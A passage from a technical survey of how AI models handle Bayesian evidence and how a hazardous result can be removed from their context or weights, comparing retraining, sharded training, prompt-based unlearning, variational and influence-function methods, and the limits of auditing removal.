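In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, $P(X) = \sum_z P(z)P(X \mid z)$. In one problem, the model estimates the probability that a textile plant will close, given several news reports and each source's track record. If one of the sources is careful, the correct probability of closure is 11.4%, and if it is careless, 37.4%. The track records imply a 25.8% chance that this source is careful. Combining these gives 30.7%, which should match a direct estimate. Potash asked for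 each number in a separate conversation and measured the gap between the direct and combined answers in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Potash gave every model the same 1,590 prompts and worded some questions three ways to separate lasting inconsistency from sensitivity to phrasing.

| Model | Mean gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
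| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The persistent gap is a root-mean-square, which weights large gaps more heavily and so can exceed the mean. It is estimated from only 83 cases, and its 95% interval excludes zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The models were nearly perfect when a synthetic problem stated every probability, and did worst on chains of claims whose evidence was given in words such as "usually". Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps.

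Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so an auditor could use the gap to flag unreliable answers without knowing the truth. The auditor could conclude much less from a small gap. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by 0.34 on average, four times its mean gap, though part of that error comes from turning words into numbers. A model that still used the 2.6 in all its answers could also pass the test, because those answers would be consistent with each other.

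Prior-fitted networks fail a similar test. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026) used networks for tabular data to predict a wine's quality in two ways. One prediction was made without the wine's colour. The other averaged the predictions for red and white, weighted by the predicted chance of each. The two differed, and every network they tested showed such discrepancies on every dataset. This proves that the predictions differ from the true distribution, but not that they differ from a posterior, because the averaged prediction also uses the colours of the other wines, and an exact Bayesian predictor could learn something from them.

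### When the answer depends on the order

Causal masking can make a model's answer depend on the order of its observations, which also makes it unclear what the correct answer after a deletion is. Suppose a program starts from an estimate of 0 and moves halfway towards each new result. From 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, it gets an estimate between 0.04 and 0.19, depending on their order. The Bayesian answer is 0.1 in every order. The program therefore has no single answer without the 2.6, and an operator could choose the order that gives the most convenient one. If software had originally sorted the results by their similarity to the 2.6, the order of the remaining results would also contain some information about it.

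*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) measures this problem with the "exchangeability error", which is the total variation distance between the predictions before and after swapping two observations. This distance is the largest difference in the probability the two predictions give to any event. A builder could run the same test on a laboratory's context set.

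The predictions are still useful despite this ambiguity. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and Sheaib (2025) split the expected excess log loss of a single ordering into the part that would remain after averaging the predictions over all orderings and the part that averaging removes. They found that transformers' predictions were closer to the Bayesian posterior predictive than to a simple estimate that ignores uncertainty, especially when there were few examples. Averaging over orderings is therefore a reasonable fix for a small context. Ten observations already have 3.6 million orderings, so an operator would have to average over a random sample of them and log which ones.

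The alternative is an architecture that ignores order. Müller and colleagues built one by leaving out the position markers that transformers normally attach to their inputs. *TabMGP* (2025) describes TabPFN as also ignoring order, so its predictions depend on which rows are in the table but not on their sequence.

### When the weights have already absorbed the result

A network trained only on simulated tables is very unlikely to have learned the 2.6 during training, because its training data included no laboratory's records. The original TabPFN was trained this way, and its successor, TabPFNv2, was trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables.

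*Real-TabPFN* (Garg, Ali and colleagues, 2025) continued the training of TabPFNv2 on 71 real tables from the public repositories OpenML and Kaggle. At each of 20,000 steps, the network received 60% of a table's sampled rows as context and predicted the other 40%, and a penalty kept the weights close to their starting point. On 29 test datasets, a normalised score of classification accuracy rose from 0.954 to 0.976, where 1 is the best result of any method on each dataset. This gain gives builders an incentive to train on real data, even though some observations then end up in the weights.

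To keep the test datasets out of the training data, Garg and colleagues used only tables with more than 10,000 rows, since all the test datasets were smaller. They also compared names and column headings, hashed rows and columns to find duplicates, and inspected the tables' descriptions by hand. A laboratory could use most of these filters to look for its hazardous result. But a hash changes completely if someone rounds a number or converts its units, and the original result's hash would not match a replicate that came out at 2.5.

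How much such a network retains about a single row is unclear. *FlexTab* (2026), which presents a network for tables trained on real data, argues that such networks don't memorise data in any meaningful way, because they are small and train to learn from the context. As evidence, it reports that its network did relatively worse on a benchmark where many datasets overlapped with the network's training data than on one where only two did. But benchmark averages can't rule out that a network has memorised one striking result.

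The risk is better documented for language models. According to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), a 2024 study showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables word for word. If a model cannot recite a table, that is only weak evidence that it was not trained on it. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) applied memorisation tests to three famous datasets. On the Iris flower data, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows correctly and Llama-8B only 5. On the Adult income and Titanic data, every model scored close to zero, although these tables are widely available online and other results in the study pointed to contamination.

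Even simulated data can carry a hazardous result into the weights if somebody designed the simulator after seeing that result. Suppose the laboratory saw the 2.6, decided that large effects were more plausible than it had thought, raised the prior variance from 1 to 4, and trained a network on the new simulator. With the 2.6 deleted from the context, this network would put the chance of an effect above 1 at 5.7%, instead of the 3.6% implied by the original prior. The laboratory can rule this out by fixing and dating the simulator before the sensitive experiment.

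### A check against an exactly solvable model

A builder can measure the approximation gap directly by choosing a prior whose posterior predictive has an exact solution. *Universal priors* (2026) does this by restricting the prior to between two and ten possible distributions, few enough to compute the exact Bayesian estimate. The trained transformer came remarkably close to it. For removal, the builder would make the comparison twice for each observation, with and without it in the context. The network's figures in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation for the chance that the effect exceeds 1:

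| | Exact posterior | Network |
|---|---|---|
| With the 2.6 | 18.6% | 16.0% |
| Without it | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Change on removal | 15.0 points | 11.6 points |

The separate rows show that most of the 3.4-point shortfall in the change comes from the network having underestimated the chance before the deletion. An auditor who looked only at the change could mistake the whole shortfall for surviving influence of the 2.6. The relevant figure is the error of 0.8 points that remains after the deletion. The builder should repeat the test on many simulated datasets, including some with rare and extreme results, and compare probabilities in the tails as well as averages. If the architecture is sensitive to order, each comparison also needs several orderings.

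The exact answer used for comparison has to be the one the network is trained to approximate. If the prior links inputs to results, the query's input is also evidence. In one example, Kobialka and colleagues calculated that a reference answer that ignored that evidence would overstate the network's error by a factor of about 95.

The main limitation is that a network trained on a complicated simulator should match that simulator's posterior, which usually can't be calculated exactly. The builder would therefore have to train a second network, with the same architecture and procedure, on the solvable prior. Good results from the second network would show that the method can work, but not that it worked for the network the laboratory uses.

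The same set-up can help detect absorption. Given only the three ordinary results, the exact posterior predictive probability that the next measurement is 2.6 or more is about 1.3%. Suppose a network trained on both simulated data and real tables gave a much higher probability, but an otherwise identical network trained only on simulated data did not. The builder would then have good reason to search the real tables for the 2.6 or a near copy.

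## Exact removal by retraining, and its cost compared with in-context examples

Suppose the builder's search does find the 2.6 in the training data of a network trained to report the posterior mean given all four results. The network answers 0.6. Its only input is the question, so the safety officer can't remove the 2.6 by editing the input. The laboratory has to change the training target from 0.6 to 0.1 and retrain the network.

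### How training mixes observations

Training works in many small steps. At each step the program computes the gradient, which measures how the loss on a few observations would change with each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. With weights $w$, loss $\ell$ and step size $\eta$, two steps on the results $y_1$ and $y_2$ look like this:

$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta\nabla \ell(w_0, y_1), \qquad w_2 = w_1 - \eta\nabla \ell(w_1, y_2).$$

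The program computes the second gradient at $w_1$, which already depends on $y_1$. So subtracting the first update from $w_2$ doesn't undo the effect of $y_1$.

A single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each result illustrates this. If the 2.6 comes first and the 0.3 second, the weight rises to 1.3 and then falls to 0.8. An operator who subtracted the logged first update would get 0.8 − 1.3 = −0.5, but a run without the 2.6 would have ended at 0.15. The results differ because the 2.6 also changed the second step, from a rise of 0.15 to a fall of 0.5.

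With a rule this simple, the operator can still calculate the right correction. Each later step halves what is left of an earlier update, so 0.65 of the original 1.3 remains, and subtracting it from 0.8 gives 0.15. In a neural network, the part that remains depends on the weights at every later step, and those weights also depended on the deleted result. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) estimates that a typical run of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the procedure described above, takes about 100,000 steps. Its method corrects the weights with a single gradient, which takes about 1/100,000 of the computation of retraining but gives only an approximation. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* compares data trained into a model to "consumables", which a customer can't return after using them.

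### Retraining, whole or in part

To remove the result exactly, the laboratory has to delete it from the dataset and run the whole training program again from new random weights. If it kept the old weights and trained them towards 0.1, it might correct the answers to the questions it trained on but leave traces of the 2.6 in other answers. It also has to redo any choices it made using the 2.6, such as picking the step size that gave the lowest error on a test set containing it.

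Retraining a large network takes a great deal of computation, and in 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues introduced a method called SISA to reduce it. The letters stand for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated, which is also roughly how it works:

1. The operator splits the dataset at random into $S$ shards.
2. A separate model trains on each shard and never receives data from the others.
3. Within a shard, the data arrives in $R$ slices, and the program saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) before each new slice.
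4. To answer a query, all $S$ models make a prediction and the program combines them, for example by averaging.

When the operator deletes an observation, only one model has absorbed it. That model goes back to the checkpoint from before the relevant slice and trains on the rest of its shard again. If training passes through the data once and the shards and slices are of equal size, the expected cost as a fraction of full retraining is

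$$\frac{1}{S}\cdot\frac{R+1}{2R}.$$

With four shards and ten slices, removing one observation means repeating about 14% of the full training on average. More slices bring this closer to 12.5%, which is half of one shard's training.

However, every query runs through $S$ models instead of one. Storage grows with $S \times R$, because the program keeps a checkpoint for every slice of every shard. After deleting an observation, the operator must destroy all the checkpoints that came after it. According to *Unrolling SGD*, increasing the number of shards also lowered performance.

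Sharding hurts performance because each model learns from only part of the evidence. In the running example, suppose one shard holds 0.2 and −0.1, the other holds 0.3 and 2.6, and each model computes the exact posterior for its own shard. The first model puts the chance of an effect above 1 at 4.7% and the second at 47.7%, for an average of 26.2%. The correct figure from all four results together is 18.6%. After the 2.6 is deleted, the second model retrains on the 0.3 alone and returns 11.5%, so the average drops to 8.1%, while the correct figure from the three remaining results is 3.6%. Removal is still exact, since this system would also have returned 8.1% if the laboratory had never measured the 2.6.

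In this example the operator could combine the two shards exactly by adding up their totals and counts. The weights of neural networks can't generally be combined this exactly. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo et al. (2025) use model merging, which combines separately trained models into one by arithmetic on their weights. An operator could then remove a dataset by leaving out its model and merging the others again. Their method groups similar tasks and keeps one merged model per group, to balance the accuracy of separate models against the storage they need. They report accuracy gains of up to 20% and storage savings of up to 75% compared with other merging methods.

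*DP2Unlearning* (2025) judges SISA impractical for large language models because saving checkpoints, retraining and answering queries take too much computation and memory. It also describes a method for recommendation systems that splits the data among adapters, small add-on modules for a fixed language model, and retrains only the adapters that were trained on the deleted item. The method answers queries as fast as before, but according to *DP2Unlearning* it uses a lot of memory, generalises poorly and scales badly to large datasets.

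Nobody knows how far the computation needed for removal could be reduced in principle. In *When to Forget?*, Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025) prove the first upper and lower bounds on the time the best unlearning algorithm needs on the hardest problem. But the proof covers only strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction and have a single lowest point. It doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses have a much more complicated shape.

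### Choosing the prompt's examples again

The alternative is to adapt the model through its prompt, so there is nothing to retrain. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2025) tested this against SISA in *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, the published version of their 2024 paper. A prompt usually has room for only a few of the available examples, so after a deletion the operator also has to choose the examples again.

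If the software picks the prompt's examples at random, exact removal is easy. If the deleted example is in the prompt, the operator replaces it with another drawn at random. Otherwise, the prompt needs no change, because its examples are already a fair random draw from those that remain.

But random examples often work less well than examples chosen to cover the range of the task. Auto Chain-of-Thought, an earlier selection method, uses k-means clustering to choose them. It represents each example as a point, sorts the points into $k$ groups, and picks a representative from each. K-means repeatedly assigns every point to the nearest group centre, then moves each centre to the average of its group. Removing any point shifts an average slightly, which can change other points' assignments in the next round. In general, the operator therefore has to cluster the whole dataset again.

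Muresanu and colleagues' own method, ERASE, uses quantized k-means, which rounds each centre to a grid. Suppose a group has 1,000 points, their average along one coordinate is 0.437, and the grid spacing is 0.1, so the program records the centre as 0.4. Deleting a point at 0.9 lowers the average to 0.4365, which also rounds to 0.4. A run without that point would have used the same centre, so nothing else changes. If the program has kept each group's total and count, it can check this quickly for every round of the clustering by subtracting the deleted point.

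Occasionally, a deletion changes the rounded centre, and the program has to cluster again. For example, an average of 0.4504 rounds to 0.5, but deleting the same point lowers it to 0.44995, which rounds to 0.4. For a group of $n$ points, one deletion shifts the average by an amount proportional to $1/n$, so the chance of crossing a rounding boundary is also roughly proportional to $1/n$. Clustering again takes work proportional to $n$, so the expected work per deletion stays about the same regardless of the size of the dataset or the language model.

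### The experiment

The experiment used LLaMA, a language model Meta released in 2023, on 15 tasks from BIG-bench, a large public benchmark. The researchers chose difficult tasks with at least 200 examples and removed the instructions from the prompts, so the model had to learn each task from the examples. Scores ran from 0 for random guessing to 100 for a human expert.

For the SISA comparison, the researchers fine-tuned all of LLaMA's weights (trained the existing model further on the task's examples), using one, two or four models. The version with one model is ordinary retraining from a saved checkpoint. They stopped at four to give each model at least 20 examples. Each model went through its data only once, so the data didn't need to be split into slices. ERASE put two, three or four examples in the prompt, and the researchers ran it ten times to measure how much the scores varied.

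On several tasks, ERASE with three or four examples was as accurate as every version of SISA. With two examples, it matched the SISA versions that need the least computation to remove data. The results differed a lot between tasks, and Muresanu and colleagues have no explanation for why prompting works on some and not others. The lay summary of *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* describes prompting as only a "sometimes effective" way for a model to learn.

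They also checked whether rounding made ERASE choose worse examples. On four tasks, both ERASE and Auto Chain-of-Thought mostly did better than random selection, and ERASE beat Auto Chain-of-Thought on three. Rounding therefore doesn't seem to do much harm, although four tasks is a small sample.

The researchers then compared the computation required on four tasks where prompting had worked about as well as SISA. WinoWhy asks whether an explanation of a pronoun's meaning is correct, Timedial asks for a missing time expression in a dialogue, Sports Understanding asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and Logical Fallacy Detection asks whether an argument is valid. The table gives the computation for removal in trillions of FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and these figures are nearly the same for all four tasks. The other columns give the computation for one query in billions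 of FLOPs.

| Method | One removal | WinoWhy | Timedial | Sports | Fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 70–71 | 13.5 | 78.6 | 7.0 | 14.9 |
| SISA, four models | 14 | 54.2 | 314.4 | 27.9 | 59.7 |
| Two examples in prompt | about 0 | 42.1 | 238.1 | 20.7 | 46.1 |
| Three examples | about 0 | 55.5 | 323.7 | 27.6 | 61.5 |
| Four examples | about 0 | 70.4 | 395.5 | 34.5 | 76.7 |

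The removal costs for SISA assume that the program has to repeat half of one model's training on average.

### When the cheaper removal pays off

Prompting makes removal almost free but makes every query more expensive, because the model has to process the examples as well as the question. Which effect is larger depends on how many queries the operator runs for each removal. If $U$ is the cost of one removal and $I$ the cost of one query, a method $M$ costs as much as the single fine-tuned model when the number of queries per removal, $x$, satisfies

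$$U_M + I_M x = U_1 + I_1 x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{U_1 - U_M}{I_M - I_1}.$$

On Sports Understanding, two examples save 71 trillion FLOPs per removal and add 20.7 − 7.0 = 13.7 billion to each query. Dividing one by the other gives about 5,200 queries. An operator who runs fewer queries than that between removals saves computation by using the prompt. One who runs more would do better to fine-tune and retrain. This table gives the break-even point for each method, worked out from the costs above:

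| Method | WinoWhy | Timedial | Sports | Fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA, four models | 1,400 | 240 | 2,700 | 1,300 |
| Two examples in prompt | 2,500 | 440 | 5,200 | 2,200 |
| Three examples | 1,700 | 290 | 3,400 | 1,500 |
| Four examples | 1,200 | 220 | 2,600 | 1,100 |

For Timedial, the preprint by Muresanu and colleagues lists values ten times smaller, such as 40 for two examples. This looks like a misplaced power of ten, because the value calculated from the preprint's own cost figures is 440.

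By this measure, two or three examples do better than SISA with four models, and four examples do slightly worse. Two examples require less computation than four-model SISA for both removals and queries, so their total is lower at any number of queries.

The break-even points are less certain than they look in the table. Muresanu and colleagues measured LLaMA's inference compute as about 265 million FLOPs per token. A common rule of thumb is two FLOPs per weight per token, and even the smallest LLaMA has nearly 7 billion weights, so the true figure is probably at least 50 times higher. The break-even points don't change if the training figures are too low by the same factor, but if only the inference figures are too low, the 5,200 drops to about 100. The inference figures also include processing the examples from the beginning for every query. An operator who kept the examples' key-value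 cache between queries would avoid most of that work, which would raise the break-even point.

A laboratory with hazardous results would probably be far above the break-even point. If it removed one result a year and asked a million questions in between, then by the Sports Understanding figures the longer prompts would take about 190 times as much computation as they saved. Grouping removals also favours retraining, since one run can remove ten results as easily as one. SISA benefits less from grouping, because ten results scattered over four shards would most likely affect all four models. Such a laboratory might still use prompts because removal takes effect immediately and an auditor can check it, but computation alone is not a good reason.

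Muresanu and colleagues leave open whether reducing the compute needed for removal must always increase the compute needed for queries. They note in their lay summary that all past efforts to speed up unlearning had increased inference compute. The adapter method for recommendation systems looks like an exception, though it has the drawbacks mentioned above.

### What the comparison leaves untested

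The experiment covers only the data used to adapt LLaMA to a task, not the data from its original training (pretraining). Exact removal of a pretraining document would require retraining the whole model. If that took a million times as much computation as the fine-tuning in this study, the break-even point for two examples would rise from 5,200 queries to 5.2 billion. But the laboratory would first need a pretrained model without the result, and the experiment doesn't show how to get one.

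It also used very small context sets. On Sports Understanding, each extra example added about 6.9 billion FLOPs per query. At that rate, a prompt with a thousand examples and no saved cache would reach break-even after about ten queries. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples would also take more compute than it did here, but the laboratory would do it only once per removal, while the longer prompt would add compute to every query.

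Choosing a few examples works for these tasks because LLaMA mostly has the necessary skills already, and the examples indicate which one to use. A posterior, however, should be computed from all the observations. If software put only 0.2 and 0.3 in the laboratory's prompt, a perfect Bayesian would return a mean of 0.17 instead of the 0.6 that all four results support. Removing the 2.6 would then be very easy only because the model wasn't using it. None of the 15 tasks involved hazardous knowledge, so the study doesn't show whether LLaMA could have inferred a deleted fact from what it had learned in pretraining.

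### Why the weights cannot prove that an item was never used

If the laboratory retrains and gives an auditor the new weights, the auditor can't establish from them that training left out the 2.6, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues made this argument in 2022 in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

For example, in a single training step with one weight $w$ and a squared-error loss, the gradient on a small batch of results is $w$ minus the batch's average. Suppose the laboratory's other measurements include 1.1 and 1.4. A batch of 2.6 and −0.1 and a batch of 1.1 and 1.4 both average 1.25, so they move the weight by the same amount. A dishonest operator could train on the first batch and log the second, and an auditor who replayed the log would get the same weight.

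In a real network, two batches rarely have identical gradients, but an operator can search many permitted batches for one whose gradient is very close to the original batch's. Rounding can make a replay differ slightly from the original run, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and a good enough forgery falls within that tolerance. An operator could therefore claim to have removed a result without changing the model, and present a log in which the result never appears.

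Tests of the weights are still useful. If a network outputs the 2.6 along with the date of the experiment, the auditor has strong evidence that it trained on that record. But if the test finds nothing, the network may still have trained on it. Muresanu and colleagues accept that exact unlearning can have this problem, and warn that an organisation could misuse easy removal to deny ever having had certain data. They also note that someone with copies of the model from before and after a removal may be able to infer the deleted item, much as subtracting the two sums of encodings revealed the 2.6.

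Evidence of removal has to come from the training process. The auditor could keep a copy of the dataset that excludes the hazardous result and run the retraining on hardware the laboratory doesn't control. With SISA, the auditor would need to retrain only one shard, provided they already trusted the records for the others.

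## Approximate removal from a trained network, and what tests find afterwards

A laboratory that can't afford to retrain its network might try to correct the existing weights instead. For a Bayesian model, a simple formula gives the right correction, and much of the research on approximate unlearning starts from it. But the formula requires the exact posterior, and a trained network has only an approximation of it.

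### Dividing a result out of the posterior

In the running example, each result has its own noise, so the results are independent of one another once the effect $\theta$ is fixed. The likelihood of the whole dataset is then a product with one factor per result. Write $z$ for the result to remove and $D\setminus z$ for the others. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta \mid D\setminus z)\, p(z \mid \theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(\theta \mid D\setminus z) \propto \frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(z \mid \theta)}.$$

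Multiplying normal densities adds their precisions, so dividing subtracts them. The posterior precision falls from 5 to 5 − 1 = 4, and the product of precision and mean falls from 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 to 3.0 − 2.6 = 0.4. The new mean is 0.4/4 = 0.1 and the new variance is 1/4 = 0.25. These values are correct, and calculating them requires only the current posterior and the result to be removed, not the other three results.

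In *Coherent Information Deletion*, Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026) derive the same rule from information theory. They score every candidate distribution by how much its information content differs from what should remain after the deletion, and prove that the posterior without the deleted data is the unique best choice. The result doesn't require the data to be independent. In general the divisor is $p(z \mid \theta, D\setminus z)$, the probability of the removed result given the hypothesis and the other results. For instance, if all four measurements shared an unknown calibration error, the other three would contain information about that error, and the operator would need them to calculate the divisor.

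The rule also applies to methods that give data more or less weight than Bayes' rule does, provided the removal uses the same weight as the training. Suppose the laboratory had counted each result at half weight, giving a precision of 3 and a mean of 0.5. Removing the 2.6 at half weight correctly leaves a precision of 2.5 and a mean of 0.08. Dividing by the full likelihood instead would give an incorrect mean of −0.55.

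### Division with an approximate posterior

Suppose a rough fit has produced a posterior with a precision of 0.9, although the result to be removed contributed 1. Dividing out that result leaves a precision of −0.1. The corresponding curve contains the factor $\exp(0.05\,\theta^2)$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away from zero, so the curve cannot be scaled to a total probability of 1 and is not a probability distribution.

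*Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (Rawat, Requeima and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case where the Laplace approximation, a standard method, leads to this failure. The prior is proportional to $\exp(-\theta^4 + 1.5\theta^2)$, and two observations contribute the factors $\exp(-(\theta+1)^2)$ and $\exp(-(\theta-1)^2)$. The exact posterior is therefore proportional to $\exp(-\theta^4 - 0.5\theta^2)$. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution to the curvature at the posterior's peak, so it drops the $\theta^4$ term and keeps only $\exp(-0.5\theta^2)$, which has a precision of 1. Each observation contributed a precision of 2, so dividing either one out leaves a precision of −1. Dividing an observation out of the exact posterior works, because the $\theta^4$ term brings the curve back down far from zero.

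Rawat and colleagues also warn that division can return a valid but wrong distribution, for example when the operator divides out data that was never in the training set. If the laboratory's records listed the sensitive result as 3.6 by mistake, the calculation would give a precision of 4 and a mean of −0.15, and neither number would look suspicious.

Division also magnifies errors where a fitted posterior is least reliable. The 2.6 is strong evidence against an effect of −1, so removing it should make such an effect more plausible. Division scales up the probability density at −1, along with any error in it, by about 88 times as much as the density at 0.6. The fit at −1 is probably poor, because training concentrates on regions where samples fall, and only about one in 5,800 posterior samples lies below −1 before the removal. About one in 72 should lie there afterwards.

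### Variational unlearning

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, turned the division rule into a training objective. Variational inference approximates a posterior by searching a manageable family, such as the normal distributions, for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior. For removal, they search for the distribution $q$ that minimises

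$$U(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[\log p(z \mid \theta)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D)\big).$$

The first term favours hypotheses that make the removed result $z$ unlikely. The second penalises moving away from the old posterior, which still contains what the model learned from the other data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that $U(q)$ equals a constant plus the divergence between $q$ and the posterior without $z$, so this balance between the terms makes $U(q)$ smallest when $q$ is exactly that posterior.

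In the running example, the old posterior scores −3.02 and the correct one −3.53, where lower is better. A distribution with mean −0.5 and variance 0.25 scores −2.81, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. A method designed only to make the 2.6 unlikely would favor this distribution.

The proof assumes that the old posterior is exact. In practice the operator has to use a fitted one, and variational fits tend to be too narrow and inaccurate wherever they assign little probability. Nguyen and colleagues propose two remedies. The first ignores the deleted data wherever the fitted posterior falls below a fraction $\lambda$ of its peak. The method removes nothing at $\lambda = 1$ and performs the full division at $\lambda = 0$. The second reverses the direction of the divergence, so the training samples come from the old fit and its unreliable tails get little weight.

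They tested both on a toy problem with two classes of points, deleting points mostly from the yellow class. With $\lambda = 0$, the original objective made the model predict blue with high probability where the deleted yellow points had been. They call this catastrophic unlearning, meaning that a model ends up considerably worse than one retrained on the remaining data. The reversed divergence performed well on the same problem without any threshold. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), still lists catastrophic unlearning as an open problem.

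On a dataset of about two million flights, the divergence between the original fit and one retrained without 100,000 of them was 4,344. With no threshold, the original objective reduced the divergence to 2,630 and the reversed objective reduced it to 455, which is much closer to retraining but does not match it.

Their experiment with images of clothing shows how easily a test can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is. They deleted 10,000 of 60,000 training images at random, and the unlearned model gave the same answer as the retrained one on 99.34% of test images. But their figures imply that the original model, with nothing removed, already agreed with the retrained one on at least 99.22%. The deleted images resembled the others so closely that removing them hardly changed the model's answers. A hazardous result, by contrast, is likely to be an observation that nothing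 else in the dataset could replace.

Rawat and colleagues tested that harder case by training a small network on 300 noisy points from a sine wave, then removing the middle 200, which left a cluster of 50 at each end. A model retrained on the remaining points should make very uncertain predictions in the gap. They compared the variational method with a version of the division rule based on the Laplace approximation. In their plots, the Laplace version shifted the predictions less but represented the uncertainty better. With some settings, the variational version's predictions also missed one of the clusters it was supposed to keep.

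Both methods were highly sensitive to a setting that controls how strongly the model forgets. Choosing this setting by comparison with a retrained model is impractical, because an operator who had a retrained model would not need unlearning. Rawat and colleagues add that tuning the prior or other settings on the full dataset makes the problem harder, since the deleted data has then influenced more than the likelihood.

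Panda, M S and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, derive a similar two-part objective for diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. To make the objective tractable, they treat the posterior as normal and the weights as independent of each other, so the guarantee for exact posteriors doesn't carry over.

### Influence functions and gradient ascent

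Most networks store a single set of weights rather than a distribution over them. Influence functions estimate how those weights would change if training had left out one observation. With $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the total training loss, the estimate is

$$w_{\text{new}} \approx w + H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(w, z).$$

The running example can be treated as a single weight $w$ trained to minimise half the sum of squared distances to the results, plus $w^2/2$ for the prior. The minimum is at 0.6 and the curvature is 5. The gradient for the 2.6 is 0.6 − 2.6 = −2.0, so the formula gives 0.6 − 2.0/5 = 0.2. The correct answer is 0.1. The error arises because the formula uses the curvature with the 2.6 still included. Without the 2.6 the curvature is 4, and dividing by 4 gives exactly 0.1. For one observation among thousands this error would be tiny, but an influential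 observation can change the curvature a lot.

For a real network the main obstacle is computation. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the operator has to invert it or approximate the inverse. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, avoid this by asking which new observation would cancel the old one. At $w = 0.6$, an imaginary result of −1.4 pulls the weight down exactly as hard as the 2.6 pulls it up. A small training step on the imaginary result is the same as a step of gradient ascent on the 2.6, one that increases its loss:

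$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,\nabla \ell(w, z).$$

With a step size of 0.25, the first step happens to give the correct weight of 0.1. A second step takes the weight to −0.525, and further steps would keep moving it away from 2.6 indefinitely. To counter this "over-forgetting", Liu and colleagues add a correction based on the remaining data and limit the size of gradients during the original training. Because of that limit, a laboratory would have to plan for removal before it trained the model.

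Cancelling an observation also affects uncertainty differently from removing it. If the laboratory actually added a result of −1.4 to its dataset, the posterior precision would rise to 6, whereas removal should lower it to 4. A network that stores only one set of weights doesn't represent this precision, but a model meant to report calibrated probabilities needs the correct value.

### Retargeting a network that samples hypotheses

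Some Bayesian problems, such as inferring the causal graph over a set of variables, have too many hypotheses to list. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds one hypothesis at a time through a series of small choices. Training adjusts the probabilities of those choices until the network produces each hypothesis with probability proportional to a score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, the network samples from the posterior.

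Removing a result divides every hypothesis's score by the likelihood of that result. Suppose, to keep the example small, that the effect can only be 0, 1 or 2, all equally likely beforehand:

| Effect | With the 2.6 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.9% | 74.7% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 24.9% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 0.4% |

A GFlowNet might first choose whether there is any effect and then choose its size. Without the 2.6, the probability of choosing "some effect" has to fall from 74.1% to 25.3%, and the probability of then choosing 1 over 2 has to rise from 95.3% to 98.4%. Each choice depends on the total score of all the hypotheses it can lead to, so the removal changes the correct probabilities throughout the network. The operator can compute the new scores easily but has to train the network again to match them.

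da Silva, de Souza and Mesquita (2024), in *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets*, developed a way to do this when new data arrives. Their method trains a new network towards the old network's distribution times the likelihood of the new data, so it never needs the earlier data. They tested it on simulated DNA, where the hypotheses are possible evolutionary trees. With seven species, the update took 1,280 seconds, compared with 2,847 for training from scratch. With eleven species, it took 2,304 seconds instead of 4,822. Accuracy was about the same.

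The method only adds data, but in principle an operator could remove a result by dividing by its likelihood instead of multiplying. With a finite list of hypotheses, this always gives a valid distribution as long as no likelihood is zero. If the deleted result had ruled out a hypothesis, that hypothesis's score would already be zero, and division could not recover the right value.

Errors are likely to be a bigger problem when removing data than when adding it. Da Silva and colleagues prove that an updated network inherits the errors of the previous one, though a large batch of new data can make them negligible. Removal brings no new data, and it scales up the probability of hypotheses that the deleted result counted against, which the old network rarely visited. In the small example, division raises the probability of no effect about eightfold relative to an effect of 1. Even when data were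 added, accuracy on the evolutionary trees declined over successive updates, although da Silva and colleagues attribute this mostly to the posterior becoming more concentrated and therefore harder to learn.

If the laboratory still has its other results, it can compute each score from the prior and the remaining data instead of dividing, then retrain from fresh weights or from a checkpoint saved before the deleted result arrived. *Generative Flow Networks* describes first training a network to sample from the prior, which is typically easier because the prior involves no data. The laboratory could keep that checkpoint no matter which results it later has to delete.

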